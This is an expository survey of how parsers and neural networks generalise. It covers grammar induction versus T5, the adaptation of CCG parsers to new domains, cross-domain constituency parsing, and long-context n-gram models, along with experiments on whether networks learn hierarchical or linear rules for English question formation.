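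NQG can fail because its rules must match the words of a question exactly. It learned from the training data that "towns" means cities, but it has no rule for synonyms it hasn't seen, and this kind of grammar can't express that two words are similar in meaning. T5 doesn't need exact matches, and its pretraining exposed it to many ways of saying the same thing.

How well NQG performs also depends on the output language. Spider pairs questions about many different databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language. On a random split of the questions, NQG answered 1.5%, or about 16 of 1,094, and got 14 of those right. On a split whose test questions were longer than those in training, it answered none. NQG's rules work best when each phrase in a question matches one stretch of the query, but a phrase often corresponds to pieces of SQL in several separate clauses. Most of the rules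 it learned therefore did little more than replace the names of tables, columns and values with NT. One covers questions of the form "what is the id of the ... named ...?".

On Spider's random split, the grammar alone scored 1.3%, a hybrid that used T5 as a fallback scored 81.8%, and T5-Base alone scored 82.0%. The hybrid improves on T5 only if the grammar answers a reasonable number of questions and is more precise than T5 on them.

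Success on generated commands did not reliably predict success on questions written by people. CGPS, a network designed for SCAN, scored 20.3% on SCAN's length test, compared with 14.4% for T5-Base. On GeoQuery's length split, CGPS scored 9.3% and T5-Base scored 39.1%. On GeoQuery's standard split, CGPS scored 62.1%, about 31 points below T5-Base. A network designed around the regularities of one artificial language may therefore not handle the variety of natural language any better.

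### New words and new constructions

Parsers trained on newspapers face a similar problem with other kinds of text. Rimell and Clark (2008), in *Adapting a Lexicalized-Grammar Parser to Contrasting Domains*, took a CCG parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts and on questions like "What king signed the Magna Carta?". The parser's first stage labelled each word with a part of speech, the second, a supertagger, gave each word a CCG type, and the third combined the types into a derivation. All three stages used statistical models with hand-designed features, not neural networks.

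Rimell and Clark retrained only the first two stages. For the supertagger, they annotated about 1,000 biomedical sentences and 1,328 questions with CCG types, but not derivations. The F-score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for relations such as subject and object. It covers only sentences for which the parser found a parse.

| | Newspaper | Biomedical | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
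| Words absent from the training text | 3.8% | 23.6% | 7.5% |
| Part-of-speech triples absent from it | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Correct CCG types, original parser | 91.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% |
| Part-of-speech tagger retrained | – | 91.2% | 74.0% |
| Supertagger retrained as well | – | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| Parser F-score, original | – | 76.0 | 64.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagger retrained | – | 80.4 | 69.4 |
| Supertagger retrained as well | – | 81.5 | 86.6 |

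Almost a quarter of the words in the biomedical text were new, yet the original supertagger did nearly as well there as on newspapers. Its accuracy fell by 20 points on the questions, which had far fewer new words but many more unfamiliar sequences of parts of speech. A common word in an unfamiliar construction can be much harder to classify than an unknown word in a familiar position, because the context misleads the tagger.

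The question "What year did the Vietnam War end?" shows how one such error spreads. Verbs rarely end a sentence in the *Wall Street Journal*, so the first stage labelled "end" as a noun. The supertagger then gave more than 99% of the probability to the type of a noun. The parser's rules for combining types worked as designed, but with the wrong type for "end" they produced a noun phrase, "the Vietnam War end".

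The training text can also lack a type altogether, such as the one that "what" needs in "What day did Nintendo 64 come out?". In the 500 test questions, 11 words needed this type, and 61 needed a rare type for "which" or "what" in questions about a subject, such as "Which river runs through Dublin?". Before any retraining, the parser still returned a parse for 94% of the questions. Many of these parses were wrong, which was hard to tell from the high coverage.

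The repair took fairly little work because most of the grammatical information in CCG is in the types of words. In a later paper on biomedical text, *Porting a lexicalized-grammar parser to the biomedical domain*, Rimell and Clark reached accuracies in the same range as those for newspapers and concluded that moving such a parser may be easier than people had thought. But someone still had to annotate sentences from the new domain, and the parser could not have worked out the missing question types from its rules.

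### Building types that never occurred

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generating CCG Categories*, trained a constructive supertagger, which builds each type piece by piece instead of choosing it from a fixed list. For a preposition that modifies a noun, it builds (NP\NP)/NP from seven pieces: `(`, `NP`, `\`, `NP`, `)`, `/` and `NP`. The type of a transitive verb, (S\NP)/NP, differs in only one piece, so examples of one type can help the network learn the other.

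The network trained on only the usual list of 425 types. In the test set of 2,407 newspaper sentences, 104 words needed some other type. A tagger with a fixed list gets all of these wrong. The generator's first choice was exactly right for 12 of them, and the correct type was among its first eight choices for 26. Ignoring small differences, such as whether a sentence is a statement or a question, raises the second figure to 45. A parser that accepts several candidates per word could make some use of this.

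Only 22 cases in the test set, about one for every 110 sentences, involved a type missing from the whole training treebank. This is close to the earlier estimate of one in 90, which was based on the number of types that occur once. Unseen types can therefore account for only a small part of a parser's errors on newspaper text, and better handling of rare types matters more. On types with between 10 and 100 training examples, a version of the generator that also used common pairs of pieces raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.8%. *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories* (2020) builds each type as a tree and likewise reports substantial gains on rare and unseen types, with no loss on frequent ones.

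The benefit outside newspaper text was small. Combining two generators with an ordinary tagger raised accuracy from 92.1% to 92.4% on Wikipedia and from 80.7% to 81.1% on biomedical text. Being able to construct the right type helps little if the tagger cannot identify it from the sentence.

Missing rules still restrict newer systems. Pareschi's CCG parser found a derivation for every sentence in a collection written by large language models, but turning those derivations into logical formulas also required hand-written rules. The original rules worked for only 40% of the sentences. They produced badly formed formulas for modifiers joined by commas, hyphenated compounds and possessives, which are all common in such text. A different set, applied to the same parse trees, worked for 97.7%. No person wrote the sentences, and the figures measure how often the system produced a formula, not how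 often the formula was correct. They still show how much a grammar's coverage can depend on a few rules.

### A similar grammar with better choices

A parser can choose the wrong analysis even when its grammar contains the right rules. Clark's experiments separate the effect of the rules from the effect of how the parser chooses an analysis by keeping the combining rules of a CCG parser largely the same and replacing its statistical components with neural networks.

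With hand-designed features, the parser had an F-score of 85.5 on newspaper text. A newer implementation with a Transformer supertagger scored 91.9, and adding a second Transformer to score phrases raised this to 92.9. The share of sentences with no errors rose from 32.9% to 54.1%. The newer implementation also accepted more types, but with the old supertagger and correct parts of speech it was only half a point better than the original on development data. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better among analyses the grammar already allowed.

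Clark gives an example from Wikipedia in which leaves and acorns are "thought to have been inspired by a carving in the cornice". The phrase beginning with "by" modifies the verb "inspired", and the phrase beginning with "in" modifies the noun "carving", though "by" and "in" are both prepositions. Choosing which word each phrase modifies depends on the particular words and on the rest of the sentence, but a plain PCFG gives a rule the same probability wherever its left-hand symbol occurs. Real text often violates this independence assumption.

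The neural parser improved considerably at linking prepositions to the words they modify. Its F-score rose from 83.6 to 93.9 for nouns and from 71.4 to 84.2 for verbs.

Clark's supertagger also makes an independence assumption, since it assigns a type to each word without taking into account the types it has assigned to the others. This works because its representation of each word already contains information about the whole sentence. The main weakness of the older models is that they ignore so much of the input, which a model can avoid even if it makes its choices separately.

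Pretraining supplies much of this information. The supertagger starts from BERT, which had already learned to predict missing words in a large amount of general text. Clark calls this stage crucial and notes that fine-tuning BERT alone works almost as well as the published design, which adds a specialised network. A treebank of 40,000 annotated sentences can't contain every common word in every common construction. Unannotated text is easier to obtain and contains far more of these combinations.

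### From newspapers to fiction, biomedicine and the web

A neural parser trained on one newspaper might still fit that newspaper's style too closely. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) tested this in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*. They trained parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* and, with no further training, evaluated them on mostly fiction (the parsed portion of the Brown corpus), biomedical abstracts (Genia) and web text (the English Web Treebank).

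Two of the parsers were not neural. The Berkeley parser is a PCFG that learns finer categories automatically, and BLLIP combines a statistical grammar with a second model that reranks its best parses. Of the neural ones, the In-Order parser builds a tree step by step and the chart parser uses a Transformer to score every possible phrase. None of them used pretraining in the first comparison, which gave these F-scores for labelled phrases:

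| Test text | Berkeley | BLLIP | In-Order (neural) | Chart (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Brown | 84.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Genia | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| Web | 77.4 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 82.2 |

The chart parser was best on every kind of text, but its error (100 minus the F-score) grew by the largest factor. Between newspaper and web text, its error rose from 6.7 to 17.8, an increase of 164%, while the Berkeley parser's rose from 9.9 to 22.6, an increase of 128%. Fried and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the progress on newspapers had made generalisation worse.

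In points, however, the chart parser lost less than the Berkeley parser, 11.1 against 12.7. The two measures rank the parsers differently because the chart parser started with fewer errors. If a new domain added ten points of error to both parsers, the one that started with fewer errors would show the larger percentage increase.

The chart parser has a higher F-score than the Berkeley parser on web text, so it is the better choice for parsing such text. However, its advantage does not carry over in full, as measured by the share of the Berkeley parser's errors it eliminates. That share is 32% on newspapers but only 21% on web text and 17% on biomedical abstracts, so some of what the chart parser had learned was specific to newspapers.

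Comparing BLLIP with the In-Order parser avoids this difficulty, since their scores on newspapers were almost identical. Outside newspapers, BLLIP did slightly better on Brown and web text and slightly worse on Genia. Fried and colleagues found a similar match between a neural and a non-neural parser of Chinese. In these experiments, neural parsers generalised to new domains about as well as non-neural parsers with similar accuracy on familiar text.

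Pretraining made a much larger difference. Adding BERT to the In-Order parser raised its F-score to 95.7 on newspapers, 93.5 on fiction (Brown), 87.8 on biomedical abstracts (Genia) and 89.3 on web text. With BERT, the parser was more accurate on fiction than it was on newspapers without BERT. BERT removed 50% of the errors on newspapers, 55% on fiction, 38% on biomedical abstracts and 49% on web text. BERT's training text was books and Wikipedia, which may explain why it helped most with fiction and least with biomedical abstracts.

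Fried and colleagues stress that BERT's relative improvement was usually no larger on new domains than on newspapers. The absolute gain was larger, 10.2 points on web text against 4.2 on newspapers, because there were more errors to remove. Fine-tuning on newspaper sentences may also have erased some of what BERT had learned about other text, but the experiment did not test this.

### The remaining value of structure

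The chart parser scores phrases separately and only requires that the chosen phrases form a tree. The In-Order parser takes into account the parts of the tree it has already built. When both used BERT, their F-scores were close, but the In-Order parser got more whole sentences exactly right, by 1.9 percentage points on newspapers, 2.8 on Brown, 2.2 on web text and 0.6 on Genia.

On text outside newspapers, the In-Order parser pulled ahead on phrases of more than about 30 to 40 words, where one part of a tree provides useful evidence about another. This advantage has little effect on F-scores because most phrases in any treebank are short. The same pattern did not appear in the *Wall Street Journal*, which may be because its median sentence has only 23 words.

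This is evidence for taking the structure of the output into account, but only indirect evidence for explicit grammars, because the In-Order parser has no written list of permitted phrase structures. A neural network chooses each step, and the procedure guarantees only that the steps build a tree.

### N-gram models with very long contexts

N-gram models don't use types or trees, so they can't fail by assigning the wrong ones, and if smoothed they give every word a nonzero probability. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the usual limit on context length. To predict a word, its model finds the longest run of text immediately before that word that also occurs in its corpus, and counts what followed it there. Unlike Katz back-off, the model shortens the context only if that context never occurs in the corpus, so it can still give a word probability zero.

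The model was tested on a varied collection of documents, with 360 billion tokens of similar text as its corpus. Documents that overlapped too much with the test set were removed from the corpus, since the model could otherwise have copied its answers. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. By this measure, the model was right 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The matched context plus the next token had a median length of seven tokens, and accuracy exceeded 75% when this length was at least 16.

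The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names once they had begun. It was poor at predicting the start of a name, which often depends on the document's topic rather than its exact recent wording. This is another form of the matching problem in NQG, because two contexts can mean nearly the same thing without sharing a useful sequence of words.

A single zero probability makes perplexity infinite, so Liu, Min and colleagues reported the perplexity of a weighted average of the n-gram model's predictions and a neural model's, as in Jelinek–Mercer interpolation, instead of the n-gram model's perplexity by itself. They used one weight where only one continuation occurred in the corpus and another where there were several, because the n-gram model was more reliable in the first case. The table gives perplexities on the test set, with all n-gram counts taken from the same 360-billion-token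 corpus. Llama 2's scores are not comparable with the others because it divides text into tokens differently.

| Neural model | Alone | With n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion weights | 14.61 | 9.93 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 7.77 | 6.76 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5.83 | 5.06 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 4.65 | 4.20 |

Even the largest network gained from exact counts. When that network gave the actual next token a very low probability, the n-gram model still predicted the token more than 20% of the time, so the two kinds of model make partly different mistakes. But larger networks in the same family generally gained less, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can't tell from these figures how much a current model would gain.

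Some of the improvement comes from additional data. GPT-2, which had not trained on the collection that supplied the n-gram counts, gained much more than GPT-Neo, which had. The largest gain was for a network trained only on public-domain text and tested on emails from the company Enron. Its perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85 when the n-gram model could consult a corpus that included other Enron emails. The counts gave the network access to a kind of text missing from its training data, so this result does not show that n-grams extrapolate well to text unlike anything in their corpus.

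The combined model had better perplexity but did not generate better text. In preliminary experiments on open-ended generation, the n-gram component sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. A wrong prediction does more damage in generation than in a perplexity test, where the next word always comes from a human document, because the wrong word becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

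## Experiments in which a hierarchical and a linear rule both fit the training data

To find out which rules a network has learned, researchers can train it on sentences that fit both a hierarchical rule, stated over the phrases of a sentence, and a linear rule, stated over the order of its words. They then test the network on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. They cannot infer the rules from a high score on ordinary text, because most sentences fit several rules at once.

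The best-known task is turning an English statement into a question. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, use statements such as "The newts do see my yak who does fly", which becomes "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?". One way to form this question is to move the auxiliary (helping verb) that belongs to the main verb, here the "do" before "see". Another is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both work here, because the relative clause "who does fly" comes after the main verb. The rules disagree when the subject contains a relative clause with an auxiliary of its own:

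| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Linear rule (move the first auxiliary) | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

An explicit grammar would contain one rule or the other, but the training questions leave a network's choice open.

McCoy and colleagues generated their sentences from a context-free grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each statement indicates whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. In training, subjects with relative clauses occur only in statements to copy, so the network never sees the corresponding questions. Networks often cut their output short or confused similar words, so the usual score is the share of questions that start with the right auxiliary.

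In a second task, tense reinflection, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "swim". In the training sentences, the two nouns always have the same number, so both rules fit. If a network follows the hierarchical rule on only one of the tasks, the reason may be a peculiarity of that task.

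### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Noam Chomsky used question formation to argue that people are born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus has two explicit premises and needs a third:

1. Children rarely or never hear sentences that decide between the two rules, such as "Will the dog that is barking bite?".
2. All learners of English nevertheless acquire the hierarchical rule.
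3. Nothing else that children hear would lead a learner with only general-purpose preferences to that rule.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the first premise in 2002, arguing that children do hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, still think children probably hear very few. Counting these sentences alone can't settle the question, because learners may differ in how many they need. The second premise has better support. DuSell and Cotterell cite a 1987 study by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama as evidence that children consistently form questions by the hierarchical rule.

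Most of the debate concerns the third premise. Critics of Chomsky have proposed that children could be led to the hierarchical rule by the statistics of word sequences, knowledge of meaning or a preference for simple grammars. In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network on speech to young children, and the network gave correct questions a higher probability than questions formed by the linear rule. But this is weak evidence that the network had learned the hierarchical rule. The linear rule turns "The dog that is barking will bite" into "Is the dog that barking will bite?", which contains the odd pair "that barking". A bigram model could reject that question without representing any phrases. Later experiments avoid this problem by making the network produce the question from the statement.

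These experiments bear mainly on the third premise. If a network with no built-in preference for hierarchy learns the hierarchical rule from ambiguous questions, such a preference is not necessary for learning the rule from that data. It is less informative if the network learns the linear rule, because another general-purpose learner might still have learned the hierarchical one.

### Recurrent networks with and without parse trees

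McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks, with 100 random seeds for each design. Most were sequence-to-sequence models built from simple recurrent units, LSTMs or GRUs (gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTMs). Some had an attention mechanism, which selected input words by either position or content. The table shows the median percentage of test items on which the network produced the auxiliary or verb form required by the hierarchical rule.

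| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention by content | 1 | 0 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| Simple unit, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking the phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped GRU, correct trees | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-shaped GRU, wrong trees | 5 | 7 |

Two of the ordinary recurrent designs usually followed the hierarchical rule for questions, but none did for tense. Their success on questions therefore does not reflect a general hierarchical bias, and McCoy and colleagues could not explain it. Part of the difference between LSTMs and GRUs arose because a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes counting positions easier. Adding a limit to the LSTM with attention by position raised its score on questions from 5% to 43%, and removing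 the limit from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Scores also varied with the random seed, ranging from 17% to 90% for the simple unit with attention by content.

The tree-shaped network combines words into phrases along a parse tree and then builds its output along another tree. With correct trees, it was the only design that favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it got 69% of the test questions entirely right, compared with close to 0% for every other design. The trees did not force this result, because the same network learned the linear rule perfectly when the training questions clearly followed it. But they helped a great deal, because the shape of the correct question's tree reveals part of the answer. It has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none next to the main verb.

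The advantage disappeared when the trees were wrong and branched to the right at every word, so a tree-shaped design alone is not enough. McCoy and colleagues also tested an LSTM variant designed to form its own implicit trees, which scored 5% on each task. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), by Michael Ginn, reports another negative result for a design with a built-in preference for trees.

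A child learns many constructions at once, and one might provide the evidence that another lacks. To test this, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on both tasks, with training data for one of them that only the hierarchical rule fit. Accuracy on the ambiguous task rose only from 1% to 9% for questions and from 4% to 17% for tense. When the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries, accuracy on tense rose to 99%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 1%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the 99% did not come from transfer between the two transformations either. Statements in the question data, such as "My zebras by the yak do read", show that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun.

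### Transformers with and without pretraining

Transformers at first did no better than recurrent networks. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Jackson Petty and Robert Frank found that transformers were even more biased towards the linear rule than recurrent networks were.

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretraining on ordinary text would change this. They fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, to form questions and to turn active sentences into passive ones. For the passive, "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" should become "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". The training examples also fit a linear rule that moves the second noun phrase to the front, which gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". The table shows how often each network moved the right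 auxiliary or noun, in percent.

| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 11 | 33 | 5 |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| T5 | 87 | – | 100 |
| BART | 96 | – | 100 |
| mT5 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| mBART | 59 | 82 | 80 |

When the networks trained from scratch did not follow the hierarchical rule, they almost always followed the linear one. Versions of the pretrained networks with randomised weights also relied mainly on linear rules, so the improvement came from the pretraining, not the larger design.

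T5 scored perfectly on passives but 0% on COGS, although both tests put a prepositional phrase inside the subject. The output in the passive task is English, which T5 knows from pretraining, and the training set includes active sentences of the tested kind for the network to copy.

These results do not refute the third premise. Pretraining text surely contains questions with relative clauses in their subjects, so the linear rule no longer fit all the training data. Mueller and colleagues also point out that these networks were trained on far more text than a child hears. Their results show that a network can learn the hierarchical rule from text without parse trees, but not that it would do so without sentences that rule out the linear one.

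### Hierarchical rules that appear late in training

Engineers often stop training once the score on held-out sentences like those in the training data stops improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers well past that point, for 300,000 steps. They trained the networks from scratch on the data of McCoy and colleagues, using ten random seeds for each network depth.

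For questions, average accuracy on the deciding sentences rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to nearly 90% by the end of training. For tense, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", an earlier name for when a network starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. Accuracy on familiar sentences was almost perfect throughout, so it did not reflect this improvement.

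The number of layers also mattered. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but very shallow or very deep networks rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues suggest that earlier Transformers failed partly because they had too few layers (one to three) or, in one case, too many (12).

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each network. The networks with the best depth were the most tree-like. But even in the networks that failed, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct parses. So a network whose best-fitting trees are roughly correct may still fail to follow the hierarchical rule on new sentences.

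### Learning to predict the statement as well as the question

Murty and colleagues had changed both the length of training and the training objective. Their Transformers were language models, which learn to predict every word of the statement and the question, whereas the earlier ones were sequence-to-sequence models. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) separated the two changes by training networks with different objectives for the same length of time.

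The statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question make up 21 symbols, counting punctuation and the marker. A language model minimises

−Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to 21

Sequence-to-sequence training minimises only the terms from i = 12 to 21, which belong to the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling gave high accuracy in all the tasks on sentences where the two rules give different answers, with an average of about 75% for both English questions and tense. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained as a sequence-to-sequence model.

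Predicting the statement evidently helps, but it is not always necessary. A 12-layer Transformer that read the statement from left to right but had to predict only the question averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds scored 100%.

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single network by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that carry out attention. After 15,000 training steps, one network scored 30% on the deciding questions. One selection of its heads scored 100% and another scored 0%, which is what the linear rule would give. The same search failed in networks with random weights, so it did not create the rules itself. Both selections remained available for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. (Networks with one head per layer are a puzzle. They averaged 70%, yet the search found neither rule in them.)

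With 10,000 deciding questions added to the 100,000 training examples, the network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the search could no longer find the linear rule. About one training example in 11 was then a deciding question, surely a far higher share than in speech to children. The result therefore does not show how few would have been enough.

### When the hierarchical grammar is the simpler one

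The linear rule looks simpler, since it does not require a parse. Ahuja and colleagues argue that a language model has to account for whole sentences, and that a grammar of whole sentences may be simpler if it uses phrases. They tested the idea on agreement between subjects and verbs, with a method that Amy Perfors and colleagues had used to study how children might learn grammar. The method scores a grammar G on data D by

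p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The factor p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data, and p(G) is a prior that favours small grammars. For example, each additional symbol halves one of the terms in the prior. The description length that guided the grammar learner NQG involves the same trade-off between fit and size.

Ahuja and colleagues wrote a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and a regular grammar in which they agree with the nearest noun. Each rule of a regular grammar produces one word, optionally followed by one symbol for the rest of the sentence. Such a grammar cannot define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, so it needs separate rules for each position. The context-free grammar needed 38 rules to cover 180 sentence patterns, and the regular grammar needed 63. The training data contained only the 120 patterns that both grammars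 allow. A smaller version had 12 shared patterns. The table gives log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, hierarchical agreement | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular, linear agreement | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
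| Any word after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar is so much simpler that it scores much better on fit and simplicity combined. With 12 patterns, the best-scoring grammar lets any word follow any other and so has no agreement rule. Consistent with this, transformers trained on sentences with the same 120 patterns chose the verb form that agrees with the subject almost 100% of the time, while those trained on the 12 patterns did so about 50% of the time.

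Two data sets are weak evidence for a general explanation. Only the larger one contains relative clauses, and this difference could also explain the result. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, and do not say that the networks contain such a grammar.

### Which sentences tip the balance

Studies differ on which rule Transformers learn when trained from scratch on question formation. Murty et al. and Ahuja et al. also found that networks trained with some random seeds learned the hierarchical rule much better than those trained with others. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, looked for an explanation in the training sentences. They kept the ambiguous questions the same, changed the statements that the network had to copy, and trained networks with 50 random seeds on each version.

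Whether the networks learned the hierarchical rule depended on centre embedding, which here means a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When the statements to copy included no such sentences, or when there were no statements to copy, all 50 networks failed to learn the rule. When all the statements had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Every network scored 100% on questions of the kind seen in training.

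Copying a statement does not show how to turn it into a question, so the questions remained ambiguous. But centre-embedded statements contain other evidence of hierarchy. In "My vultures that our peacock hasn't applauded haven't read", an example from Mueller and colleagues, "haven't" agrees with the distant "vultures", not the nearer "peacock". A language model must predict that word when it first reads the statement, whereas a sequence-to-sequence model only has to reproduce it later, which it can do by copying. This may be why both the training objective and the centre-embedded statements matter. If so, the networks learned from agreement that sentences have phrases and then used those phrases to form questions. That would count against the third premise, because other sentences would have supplied the evidence that the questions lacked.

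Linguists have had a related dispute about how complex a child's input must be. According to Qin and colleagues, Kenneth Wexler argued in 1980 that all the rules of English syntax are learnable from sentences with limited nesting of clauses. David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that even simpler examples of a particular rule are enough if the child's other input is rich. The copying experiment fits Lightfoot's view because the networks learned the question rule from simple questions once they had seen complex statements.

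To measure instability, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes in its accuracy on the deciding questions:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Stable runs, which changed little, always ended at 0% or 100%, which means they had settled on one of the rules. Unstable runs ended in between. Mixing centre-embedded statements with ones that favour the linear rule made more runs unstable, and the stable runs then split between the two rules. When only 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, some seeds ended at 100% and others at 0%.

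The variety of syntax trees in the training data also affected how networks generalised. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different trees among centre-embedded statements, keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five trees, networks applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But variety does not inherently favour the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements favoured the linear rule, more variety in the other 1% made networks settle on the linear rule.

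Qin and colleagues conclude that late generalisation occurs when parts of the training data support different rules, and that without this conflict a network adopts one rule straight away. The composition of the training set can therefore be used to predict which rule a network will learn when nearly all the data supports one rule, but not which rule a particular seed will learn from a mixed set.

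### Giving a network a stack

DuSell and Cotterell changed the network instead of the data, adding a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. The network can push a new item onto the top or pop the top item off, which uncovers the one below. Parsers use stacks to track unfinished phrases. In "My raven that doesn't sleep does change", a parser could push the subject "my raven", push the relative clause on top of it, and pop the clause after "sleep". The subject is then on top again, so the next auxiliary, "does", belongs to the main clause.

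Ordinary training needs operations that it can adjust by small amounts, and a program either pushes or doesn't. A superposition stack therefore carries out every operation in part. If the network gives pushing a probability of 0.7, doing nothing 0.2 and popping 0.1, the new top is a blend:

new top = 0.7 · (new item) + 0.2 · (old top) + 0.1 · (item below the old top)

The weakness of this design is that it applies the same three probabilities to every possible history of the stack. If a word ends a clause under one analysis of the sentence but not under another, the network should pop only under the first, but a superposition stack has to pop by the same amount under both.

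A nondeterministic stack keeps such analyses apart. It adds a small set of states and a small set of symbols that label the stored items (three of each in these experiments), and the weight of each operation depends on the current state and the symbol on top. For each combination of a state q and a top symbol y, the network reads

Σ ψ(π) v(π) / Σ ψ(π)

Here π is a possible sequence of operations, ψ(π) is the product of their weights, and v(π) is the item that the sequence leaves on top. The upper sum covers the sequences that end in state q with y on top, and the lower sum covers all sequences. As in the inside algorithm for PCFGs, the network uses a table to compute these sums without listing every sequence. It can therefore delay choosing a parse until later words resolve the ambiguity.

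DuSell and Cotterell replaced one or two attention layers of a small Transformer (about 200,000 weights) with stacks. They trained it as a language model on the sentences alone, without parse trees, until the validation score stopped improving. The table gives the probability of the outputs for the English questions on which the two rules differ, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer | Whole question, hierarchical rule | Whole question, linear rule | Right first auxiliary |
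|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 65% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 33% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 70% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86% |

Earlier networks without parse trees typically got 0% of whole questions right, so 32% is a large improvement. The measure is also demanding, because a network that gave each word of a ten-word question a probability of 0.9 would score only 35%. But the standard deviation between runs was 19 points. The tree-shaped network of McCoy and colleagues, which received the correct trees, also reached 69%, though on a more lenient measure. The 65% for the Transformer without a stack is notable too, because it was reached without the prolonged training that Murty and colleagues used.

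Results on other tasks were mixed. On a version of tense reinflection in which every verb has the auxiliary "do", one nondeterministic stack raised the probability of the correct sentence from 15% to 42%, but the network still gave the linear rule's sentence a higher probability, 52%. For German questions, the network always got the first auxiliary right but gave the whole correct question a probability of only 0.4%. For English passives, the probability of moving the right noun was 61%, with a standard deviation of 46 points.

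A stack therefore makes a network more likely to learn a hierarchical rule but does not guarantee that it will. The stack in a conventional parser differs in this respect because the parser's designer writes the rules for pushing and popping.

### The limits of 75 words

A high score in these tests shows that a network did not follow the linear rule under test, but it may have used another shortcut. In the agreement task of Ahuja and colleagues, for example, a network could get every main verb right by matching it to the first noun. They therefore also scored all the verbs, a measure on which a network using this shortcut would get 33% of sentences right. Their Transformers did much better. Most of the other scores in these studies, however, depend on a single word.

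The sentences are also very uniform. Each statement in the question data has at most one relative clause, in either the object or the subject. A network could pass the test without being able to handle a relative clause inside another, which a grammar with a recursive rule would cover automatically.

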